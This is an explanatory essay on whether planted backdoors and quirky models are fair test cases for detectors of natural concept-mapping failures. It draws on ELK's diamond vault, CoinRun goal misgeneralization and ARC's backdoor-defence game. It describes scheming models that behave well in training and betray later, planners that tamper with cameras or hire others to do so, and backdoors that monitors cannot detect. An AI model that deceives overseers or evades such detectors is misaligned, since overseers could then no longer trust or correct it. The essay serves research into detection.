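# Validity of backdoors and planted quirks as stand-ins for natural concept-mapping failures

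## Concept mappings, how they fail, and why testers plant failures

People often read a neural network's outputs, or the numbers inside it, as statements about the world, such as "this scan shows a tumour" or "this answer is true". Such a reading can be right on every input anyone has checked and wrong on the next, with no visible sign that anything has changed. Researchers build detectors to catch these failures, but test them mostly on models in which they have deliberately planted failures, because natural ones are rare and hard to recognise. These tests are fairly easy to run, but it is much less clear what their scores imply about natural failures.

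The standard example is a diamond in a vault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a security system built around a predictor. This model takes in what a camera shows and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the judges assume the diamond is there if it appears in the video. This assumption fails if someone tampers with the camera or leaves a fake on the pedestal. The predictor can then be entirely accurate about what the camera will show even though the diamond is gone.

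A concept mapping is the rule by which a person reads a model's internal state or output as a statement about a human concept, such as taking "the diamond appears" to mean "the diamond is in the vault". A concept-mapping failure is an input on which that reading is false but looks as confident and plausible as usual. Judges who see a sharp picture of a fake diamond have no reason to look again, as they would if the picture were blurred. More cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the cameras at once. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Mark Xu gave the extreme case of a lone survivor who had access to every sensor ever made but still could not tell whether everyone else was alive.

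One way to try to make the model report the truth is to train an added component to answer questions such as "is the diamond still on the pedestal?". Christiano and colleagues described two rules that this component could learn. Suppose the predictor represents what is at each position in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A "direct translator" finds the diamond among these positions and converts its position into the human category. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Both rules give the same answers on training examples where people can tell what happened, so the training data doesn't favor the honest one. They give different answers only when the video would fool a person. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, described the core difficulty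 as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The detection problem

Nobody can list in advance every way of faking a diamond, so in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed characterizing the normal case and flagging departures from it. Let $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$ be the model combined with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. Let $D$ be a dataset on which $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and on which the diamond appears on camera only because it is really there. Given a new input $x^*$, the task is to determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ arises for the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much arises for some new reason.

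Researchers call this task mechanistic anomaly detection and call $D$ the trusted set. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) stated a version closer to practice in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. A defender receives a trained model and a set of examples on which it behaves normally, but knows nothing about how the model was trained. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the model's output comes from the same mechanisms that it uses on those examples or from different ones.

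This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for strange inputs. A model that learned to add small numbers may use the same algorithm to add two huge ones, even though the input is new. When a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the mechanism that produces it changes. On $D$, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays in place. In the robbery, it stays the same only because the robber made the fake look like the diamond.

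Other cases are harder to sort. Filan asked Xu about an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then attacks, after a training period that covered only 40 days. Because the same check runs each day, it is unclear whether there is a new mechanism on day 50. Xu answered that any explanation of the good behaviour in training includes the premise that the check always comes out the same way, and on day 50 that premise is false. This seems right, but it invites false alarms. Xu acknowledged that when someone in 2024 uses a system whose training data all predate 2023, a condition that held throughout training has also changed. The Alignment Research Center described a similar problem in the vault example. If $D$ contains no attempted robberies, a clever defence that actually stops a robber is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to stay on camera.

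An anomaly is therefore not the same as a concept-mapping failure. Xu thought the difference was manageable for inputs drawn from the same distribution as $D$. With a million trusted samples, a detector that flags everything unprecedented should raise a false alarm on about one input in a million. That bound no longer holds when the inputs come from a different distribution, which is when people most want the detector.

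### A simple detector, a probe and a score

Christiano's formulation leaves "reason" undefined, and the essay is open about lacking an adequate definition. Practical detectors mostly substitute something measurable, namely the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an output. The simplest common method, one of many that Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, goes as follows:

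1. Run the model on every input in the trusted set and record the activations at a chosen layer, one vector $h$ per input.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together.
3. Run the model on a new input, take its activation vector $h$ at the same layer, and compute the Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$.
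4. Treat a larger distance as more suspicious.

The covariance matters because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Take two uncorrelated directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. A new activation 6 units from the mean has a distance of 6 if it lies along the first direction, which is extreme, but only 0.6 if it lies along the second, which is unremarkable. If the trusted set has fewer examples than the vectors have dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. One solution is to keep only the directions with the most variance, and Johnston and colleagues also tried a variant of this.

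The distance measures only where an activation lies relative to the trusted ones. A new mechanism that produces ordinary-looking activations would go undetected, and Keenan and colleagues note that attackers can craft inputs to do this. Their own detector uses losses rather than activations. It makes many small perturbations to the model's parameters and measures whether the loss on the new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. If the two move independently, the detector flags the input as anomalous.

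A linear probe uses the same activations but needs labels. For example, the researcher collects examples labelled true and false, then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. In the simplest version, $w$ is the mean activation of the true examples minus that of the false ones. The probe scores a named concept, whereas a Mahalanobis distance measures only how unlike the trusted set something is.

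A probe is thus a concept mapping too, and it can fail like one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a probe fitted where the model answers correctly may learn to track either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. Both fit the data, and only inputs that the model answers wrongly can separate them. This is the same ambiguity as between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the mapping here is a single weight vector.

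To compare detectors, researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a detector scores a random failure above a random normal input, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. Suppose a detector gives three failures the scores 9, 6 and 3, and three normal inputs the scores 5, 2 and 1. There are nine pairs to compare:

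| | Normal input, score 5 | Normal input, score 2 | Normal input, score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, score 9 | failure higher | failure higher | failure higher |
| Failure, score 6 | failure higher | failure higher | failure higher |
| Failure, score 3 | failure lower | failure higher | failure higher |

The failure scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

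AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold for raising an alarm, which is convenient in research. Anyone using the detector has to choose one, and as Mallen and colleagues note, the choice depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. It also depends on how rare failures are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, and one input in 10,000 is a failure. Out of a million inputs, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

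The AUROC also depends on which failures the tester included. If the tester replaced the failure that scored 3 with a more blatant one that scored 8, the AUROC would rise to 1.0 with no change to the detector.

### Why testers plant failures

Researchers can fit a Mahalanobis detector without examples of failure, but to test it they need inputs on which they know the usual reading is false. A natural failure is a concept-mapping failure that arises from ordinary training and use. A planted failure is one that researchers deliberately train into a model, and it comes in a few standard forms.

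A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model behaves much as it would without the backdoor. The trigger may be a small checkerboard pattern in an image model, or a phrase, a combination of phrases or a topic in a language model.

A quirky model answers correctly in one context and by a faulty rule in another. Mallen and colleagues trained theirs to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted property so that they can study the property or methods for finding it. Backdoored and quirky models are both model organisms. The term comes from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists use rodents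 and other animals as stand-ins for humans because the animals are easier to study.

Testers plant failures mainly because they lack labels for natural ones, which are silent and so cannot be recognised by looking at them. Mallen and colleagues wanted methods for questions that human experts cannot answer, but observed that experiments on such questions are impractical because there is no ground truth to measure against. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found the same obstacle in work on strategic deception, where labelling a case requires a claim about the model's beliefs and aims. They concluded that cases collected "in the wild" are often at least as hard to label as constructed ones, because more rival explanations fit the behaviour. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic had already argued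 that models that are very good at deception will escape notice, so research should begin with models that the researchers have made deceptive themselves.

Planting failures also gives testers more of them to study. If a failure occurs once per 10,000 outputs, a tester who wants a hundred failures has to go through about a million outputs and recognise every failure among them. Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because of this sort of scarcity, saying that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally in natural settings. With a backdoored model, a tester can insert the trigger into as many inputs as the experiment needs. The models are also cheap enough to make in bulk. Mallen and colleagues produced 96, one for each pairing of eight base models with twelve datasets.

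Planting failures also lets researchers control what varies. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in medical models. For each bias, they built two sets of patient descriptions that differed only in whether the triggering feature was present. A difference in a detector's scores between the two sets therefore cannot come from the topic or difficulty of the question, although it can still come from the trigger itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) cites confounding variables and unknown ground truth as the reason for inducing failures instead of looking for natural ones. Control also matters for comparing methods. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools across many hidden behaviours and several ways of training them in. Contests in which human teams search a model for a hidden objective do not allow such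 comparisons, because a team cannot repeat the search once it has learned the answer.

Christiano recommended backdoors on similar grounds. They provide two clearly different mechanisms in one model, they make it easy to tell whether a detection method works, and even tiny models can have them. He also called them "much more artificial" than the distinction between a real diamond and a tampered camera. He suggested a harder version, in which an attacker designs the backdoor after seeing the defence, and a list of less artificial behaviours to test on. The Alignment Research Center noted in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that an adversary makes a backdoor, while the failure it stands for comes out of ordinary training.

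Researchers who test on planted failures rely on such differences not mattering much. Keenan and colleagues write of a hope that detection methods will generalise to problems that arise naturally, and Wang and colleagues of an implicit assumption that model organisms are representative enough of deployed models. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, because a model that misbehaves on a trigger phrase may be doing something closer to a conditioned reflex than to strategic deception, and a detector could catch one and miss the other. They say that nobody can yet test whether detectors transfer to strategic deception, because examples with trustworthy labels are lacking, but they do not claim that transfer will fail. The same question arises for concept-mapping failures in general, namely whether a detector that catches planted failures would also catch natural ones.

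## Which natural failures a planted one can represent

Whether success on planted failures carries over to natural ones depends partly on how the natural ones come about. In a new-process failure, the model produces the familiar reading by an internal process that it did not use on the trusted set. In a same-process failure, the model uses the same process as before, but on an input where that process no longer tracks the concept. In an unsettled case, people do not agree on whether the concept applies. Backdoors and quirks seem to resemble only new-process failures. If so, a good score on them is weak evidence about same-process failures and unsettled cases.

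### New-process failures

Camera tampering is the usual example. If a robber plugs a recording into the camera, the predictor still predicts a diamond on the screen, but no longer because light reflects off one. In an essay for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano applies the same reasoning to a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances are too weak to move its atoms out of place. The robbery is an enormous disturbance, and the atoms end up in the same arrangement only because the robber engineered it.

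In one of the essay's more everyday examples, a language model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly, or it may represent the character as ignorant or dishonest. The text could be identical either way, so anyone who takes wrong answers as a sign of gaps in the model's knowledge will misjudge the story about a liar.

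It is an assumption, though, that tampering always involves a new process. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this assumption using a test for prime numbers. A number $n$ passes the Fermat test for a randomly chosen $a < n$ if dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$. Every prime passes, and most composite numbers that pass for one random $a$ fail for a second. But a few composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because no prime factor repeats and because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide $561 - 1 = 560$.

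The test runs the same steps on 561, which is not prime, as on 563, which is, so someone who reads "pass" as "prime" can be wrong with nothing unusual in the computation. The two numbers pass for different reasons, but no step of the test records the difference. ARC worries that a predictor could likewise run the same steps for tampering as for actions whose outcomes are actually good. A planner that searches for actions with good predicted video would then find tampering, much as someone who searches for "primes" with a rare extra property may end up with Carmichael numbers such as 561. Better primality tests do separate the two, and the essay reports finding no clear example of distinct mechanisms that cannot be told apart efficiently. Even so, it gives only about a 20% chance that a general principle that distinct mechanisms can be told apart is both true and strong enough to rule out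 tampering. Tampering, the standard example of a new-process failure, might therefore turn out to be a same-process one.

### Same-process failures

The best-studied case is an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent to cross a level from left to right, avoid enemies and obstacles, and collect a coin, which was the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, describes this placement as the game's default, so nobody had to arrange it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

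On the training levels, "it is going for the coin" and "it is going right" both described the agent's behaviour, so training never tested one description against the other. Someone watching the training would have chosen the first, but only the second holds on the new levels.

Readings of the agent's internal numbers fail too. The agent has a component called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and a high estimate could easily be misread as "the coin is near". Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic's estimates and the agent's behaviour also suggested different substitute goals. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate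 peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

These failures are hard to label. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline that moves right at random. The agent often runs into the coin by accident. The reading "the agent will get the coin" is therefore wrong in about 41% of levels, while "the agent is after the coin" is wrong in all of them. A tester has to choose between these readings before calculating an AUROC.

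A tester also has to rule out incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by separating "distinguishing" levels, where the intended and substitute goals call for different behaviour, from levels where they don't. The researchers checked that poor scores on distinguishing levels came mainly from agents pursuing the substitute goal rather than playing badly.

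### Unsettled cases

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things. The training doesn't settle which, and the designers may never have thought about it. If they didn't, their concept of the goal doesn't cover this case.

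In the vault, the equivalent is a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and then reassembles. A participant in the online discussion *What we're actually doing is here is defining "automated ontology identification"* used this case to argue that a system for reporting on the diamond doesn't need to give a definite answer for every input. It could answer "ambiguous" when in doubt, and a planner that accepts only plans for which the system answers "yes, the diamond is safe" could still find usable plans.

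An unsettled case is not strictly a concept-mapping failure, because the reading is neither true nor false. But it causes similar trouble if the system reports a confident "yes". Because it has no correct label, an AUROC cannot measure how well a detector handles it. The tester would have to measure how often the system abstains on inputs that people find ambiguous and how often it abstains on clear ones. Planted failures don't help with this, because they are planted so that the tester knows the right answer.

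### Does a backdoor resemble only a new process?

A quirky model's answer depends on whether the prompt names Alice or Bob, so something inside the model must register the name and pass this information on. A backdoored model likewise needs an internal switch that responds to the trigger, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that triggered inputs produce abnormal activations. The CoinRun agent needs no such switch, because it goes right whether the coin is at the end of the level, in the middle or missing.

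One objection is that this depends on how finely one divides up processes. One could describe a backdoored model as running a single process on every input, "look for the trigger, then act accordingly", which would make a backdoor a same-process failure. Xu's example of the system that checks the date every day has the same ambiguity. I don't expect a definition to settle this, but detectors compare activations or losses, which don't depend on how we describe the process. A trigger must change the activations to change the output, while a moved coin doesn't have to change anything beyond the first few layers.

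Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on the CoinRun agent itself in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their system handed control to an expert agent that could find moved coins whenever a detector's score passed a threshold. Their first detectors measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. These mostly triggered when the agent reached the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. They then fitted an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD to the agent's activations on normal levels. This worked better, but only about as well as handing over control at random, and its alarms did not correlate with the appearance of the coin.

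To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two hand-over rules directly on the test levels, which a real defender could not do. The rule that used the raw image handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used only the agent's activations did so 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the activations do not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because training rewarded the rules for reaching coins, not for detecting them, and the activations came only from the agent's penultimate layer. Still, it fits the argument well, since the moved coin was visible in the image but the agent's internal state gave a detector little information about it.

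The theory behind Keenan and colleagues' detector supports the same conclusion. They argue that a hidden mechanism must depend on parameters that can change without affecting normal behaviour, because otherwise it would have damaged normal performance and been noticed. The loss on a triggered input therefore changes independently of the loss on trusted inputs. But an agent that runs past a coin relies on the same parameters it uses in normal levels, so by this reasoning the losses should change together and the detector should not flag the failure. Keenan and colleagues have preliminary evidence that their method also detects adversarial images and images from outside the training distribution, but these are unusual in ways that a familiar coin in a new place may not be.

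Same-process failures can sometimes be detected. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method for training agents as decision trees that people can read. In its case study, a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner, the tree helps reveal that an agent has learned to go to that corner instead of to the goal. This works by reading the agent's rule rather than comparing activations across inputs, but large neural networks have no such readable rule.

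### A worked example

A simple example illustrates how much the kind of failure can matter. Suppose a model's activations have 100 dimensions, each an independent standard normal variable on trusted inputs. A planted switch shifts the activations by 4 along one direction $u$ and leaves their spread unchanged.

Take first a detector that scores each input by $u \cdot h$, its position along that direction. Normal inputs have scores with mean 0 and failures have scores with mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random failure and a random normal input has mean 4 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the AUROC is

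$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.998.$$

The full Mahalanobis distance does much worse. The covariance matrix here is the identity, so the squared distance is just the sum of 100 squared activations. On trusted inputs it has mean 100 and variance 200. The shift adds $4^2 = 16$ to the mean and raises the variance to 264. Treating both distributions as roughly normal gives

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{16}{\sqrt{200 + 264}}\right) \approx 0.77.$$

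The detector adds up variation from all 100 directions, and 99 of them contain only noise. In 1,000 dimensions, the same shift would give an AUROC of about 0.60.

Now take a same-process failure whose activations have the same distribution as the trusted ones. Both detectors score 0.5. If the failing inputs happened to produce activations closer to the mean than usual, the Mahalanobis detector would do worse than chance. The table gives the results for other shifts in 100 dimensions:

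| Size of shift | AUROC, score along $u$ | AUROC, full Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The score along $u$ detects the planted failure better than the Mahalanobis distance does, but the tester can find $u$ only from examples of that failure. Suppose a natural new-process failure also shifts the activations by 4, but in a direction perpendicular to $u$. The score along $u$ then falls to 0.5, while the Mahalanobis distance still gives 0.77. The ranking of the two detectors reverses, even though the backdoor was supposed to represent this kind of failure.

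### Training on the failure, and sharp cues

A planted failure can also differ from a natural one in how it arises. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that a model with an ordinary backdoor has practised its bad behaviour, because its training data included examples of the trigger together with the unwanted output. A scheming model behaves well in training only to serve some other aim, and the main worry is that it would misbehave "zero-shot", without ever having done so in training.

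This affects which defences make sense. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, since it continues the training without the poisoned examples. But for a scheming model, it is just more of the training the model has already had. A method could therefore score well on a benchmark made of backdoors and be useless in the natural case. Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples, or correlations that hold in training and then break (as in CoinRun), might be better stand-ins in this respect. They also acknowledge that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether this is so.

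A natural failure can still be a trained behaviour. A language model that writes about liars learned to do so from its training data, and Jenner and colleagues group such cases with backdoors in this respect. In CoinRun, by contrast, training never rewarded the agent for missing a coin. The failure arose because the training levels did not rule it out, and small changes to those levels make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere.

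The cue for a planted failure is also usually all-or-nothing, such as whether a prompt contains "Bob". Natural failures can come in degrees, as another of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments suggests. They trained agents to find cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region where it could appear. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. For an agent in the middle of this range, "it is heading for the cheese" is partly true. Similarly, a deployed model's inputs may drift away from the trusted set over months, with activations that shift by 1 long before they shift by 4. In the worked example, the Mahalanobis detector would barely detect the early drift, and a test set with a sharp trigger would contain none of these slightly shifted inputs.

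### Usual reasons and harmless novelty

Even for new-process failures, flagging unusual reasons may not flag the right inputs. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, raised two objections in a sequence of posts that ARC recommends.

Matolcsi's first objection concerns scheming models. Christiano had hoped that a betrayal would count as a new mechanism because it changes the model's decision to answer honestly, which stays fixed during training while the answers vary with the model's beliefs. Matolcsi replied that a schemer may behave well in training and betray later for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. If it also committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training, the betrayal would be even less new. He expects that defining "the usual reason" narrowly enough to exclude betrayal would produce many false alarms. Tests with backdoors don't expose this problem, because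 the trigger already separates normal cases from abnormal ones.

The other objection concerns clever defences that the trusted set never contained. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI system defends the vault with nanobots of its own. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition would count camera tampering as abnormal and this defence as normal. He suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off a false alarm, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. He also doubted that the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had a working algorithm to disagree about.

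ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI system actually defends the diamond, removing half of its actions may let the robber succeed, in which case all the cameras will show an empty vault. If the system instead tampers with two cameras, removing half of its actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. The proposal therefore uses the predictor to work out what the sensors would show if only some of the actions took place, and treats a plan as suspicious if any subset leads to contradictory readings. The nanobot defence should pass this check because, even half-finished, it should not make the cameras disagree.

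An appendix to Christiano's 2022 essay contains an earlier version of the idea, in which a camera monitors a diamond resting on a pressure plate. When the diamond is safe, that fact explains both sensors' normal readings, even if keeping it safe took a clever defence. When a robber tampers with both sensors, no single fact about the diamond explains the two readings. A detector could trace the causes of the readings back to where they first meet and check that this common cause is the diamond being safe.

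Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several doubts about it:

- Nobody knows how to delete parts of a plan written in a form that people cannot read, or parts of the explanation for why it works. If one deletes "gravity is constant" from the explanation of an honest defence, it is unclear whether the predicted picture stays coherent.
- The number of subsets grows exponentially. A plan with 50 actions has about $10^{15}$ of them. He worries less about this, since an efficient search could probably help.
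- The system might hire people or build another AI system to do the tampering. Half of a hiring plan may lead to no tampering at all, so the cameras would never disagree.
- A robber may tamper with the cameras too. If the system honestly defends every camera, deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras exposed, the readings conflict, and the check flags an honest plan.

ARC accepts that it has no answer to the problem of the tampering robber. Matolcsi does support similar but simpler experiments, such as adding noise to a model's activations to see whether this reveals signs of tampering.

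Mike Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the group has mostly set mechanistic anomaly detection aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all. He added that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gave a similar account in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes that explanations of a model's behaviour will help define training objectives in terms of what causes good-looking results, but he expects finding those explanations to be the main bottleneck.

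## Whether a hard enough backdoor covers the natural case

A second justification for planting failures doesn't require them to resemble natural ones. If a planted failure is at least as hard to detect as the natural one, a detector that catches the first should also catch the second. Engineers use similar reasoning when they test a bridge with a heavier load than they expect it to carry.

Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) sorts model organisms by purpose:

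- Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible, to stress-test a safety technique. Ward's examples include password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and AuditBench, whose makers hardened its models against confessing.
- Natural organisms show how a failure could emerge from realistic training. One example is the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow task.
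- Constructed organisms have a property that researchers trained in directly, often by a method that no developer would use on a real product. The purpose is to learn how a system with that property behaves.

One reply in the comments adds that worst-case organisms don't need realistic mechanisms, while constructed ones should behave like the real thing but don't need to be difficult. A tester could use the same backdoored model for either purpose, but would have to defend a different claim for each.

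Ward wrote that the hope with worst-case organisms is that preventing their bad behaviour is "strictly harder" than preventing it in the real model. One commenter called relying on such a hope "patently bad security mindset" and argued that a model organism can show that a failure mode exists but never that it doesn't. Ward replied that the method requires good reason to believe the problem is harder, not just hope. That seems right, but then someone has to give that reason for each organism, and the post mostly doesn't. It comes closest with an example from research on controlling untrusted models, in which a red team optimises the model to make its deployment go badly.

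### Letting the attacker move second

Let $s(x)$ be a detector's success rate on failure $x$. A commenter in the online discussion *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* pointed out that the minimum of a quantity can't exceed its average:

$$\min_{x \in X} s(x) \le \mathbb{E}_{x}[s(x)].$$

Anything acceptable in the worst case is therefore acceptable on average. But this helps only if the natural failure belongs to the set $X$ and the tester has found the minimum. Suppose a tester plants three backdoors, and the detector catches 99%, 95% and 90% of their triggers. Then 90% is a lower bound on the detection rate for the natural failure only if that failure is no harder to detect than the hardest of the three backdoors, and this doesn't follow from the inequality.

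In a 2022 essay for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano proposed making the defender commit to a detector before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. He thought that if a defender reliably won under this rule, it would be meaningful evidence that people can tell mechanisms apart. In an ordinary benchmark, the backdoors come first, so developers can tune their detectors to them. The score along $u$ in the previous section's worked example is an extreme case of such tuning, and an attacker who moves second can defeat it by choosing a different direction.

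Christiano also distinguished this task from inspecting a model "at rest", without a suspicious input to examine, which he expected to be far harder. Strong results now support that expectation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for one broad class of networks, a backdoored model can be statistically almost indistinguishable from an honest one, even to someone who sees every weight.

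### ARC's game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the proposal into a formal game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$. Each function in the class outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from $D$ to be the trigger.
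3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on a random input from $D$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more inputs from $D$, and has to say which case it is.

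Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose it, they would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Nothing would then show which function was the original and which was the backdoored version.

It also matters that the attacker chooses $f$ before learning the trigger. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single "password" and 0 on everything else. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could make it the password in $f$, then choose a different password for $f^*$. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function with a random password and an input that is almost certainly not the password, and could only guess.

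### What a defender with unlimited computing can do

The first main result depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For example, the class of rules "output 1 if $x$ is at least $t$", with one rule for each threshold $t$, has VC dimension 1. Choosing $t$ can give any single input either label, but no $t$ gives the smaller of two inputs a 1 and the larger a 0. ARC describes the VC dimension of neural networks as similar to their number of parameters.

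With $d$ for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Near-certain detection is therefore possible if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

A larger $\varepsilon$ defeats the defender. Suppose the class can give $d$ inputs any combination of labels, $D$ is uniform over those inputs, and $f$ is a random labelling of them. The attacker flips only the label of $x^*$, which changes the function on a fraction $1/d$ of inputs. The result is also a random labelling, so the defender can't distinguish it from an unchanged function.

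When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the defender can win by "distillation plus ensembling". The defender draws inputs from $D$, labels them with the suspect function and trains a new copy on them. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote of the copies on the suspicious input, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and each copy learns from 10,000 inputs. The chance that a sample contains any input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree is

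$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

So even if the defender holds $f^*$, about 99 out of 100 copies learn only from labels that $f$ would also have given. These copies can still make ordinary learning errors, but a classical result guarantees a learning method whose error rate on a new random input is at most $d/m$ after $m-1$ examples, or about 1% for $d = 100$. The bound also applies to the trigger, since it is a random draw from $D$. Most copies therefore predict $f(x^*)$, while $f^*$ gives the opposite answer.

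Larger samples reduce the learning error but are more likely to contain a disagreement:

| Inputs per copy | Chance that the sample contains a disagreement | Upper bound on learning error, $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 200,000 | 18% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.01% |

Voting corrects for the disagreements as long as they affect a clear minority of copies. It doesn't help as much with learning errors, because a particular input may be hard for every copy. The proof therefore gives each copy a sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, or 200,000 here, and relies on the vote to outweigh the 18% of copies whose samples contain a disagreement. With 2,000 copies, its bounds give the defender at least a 99.8% chance of winning. With a million inputs per copy, most samples contain a disagreement, and the argument no longer works.

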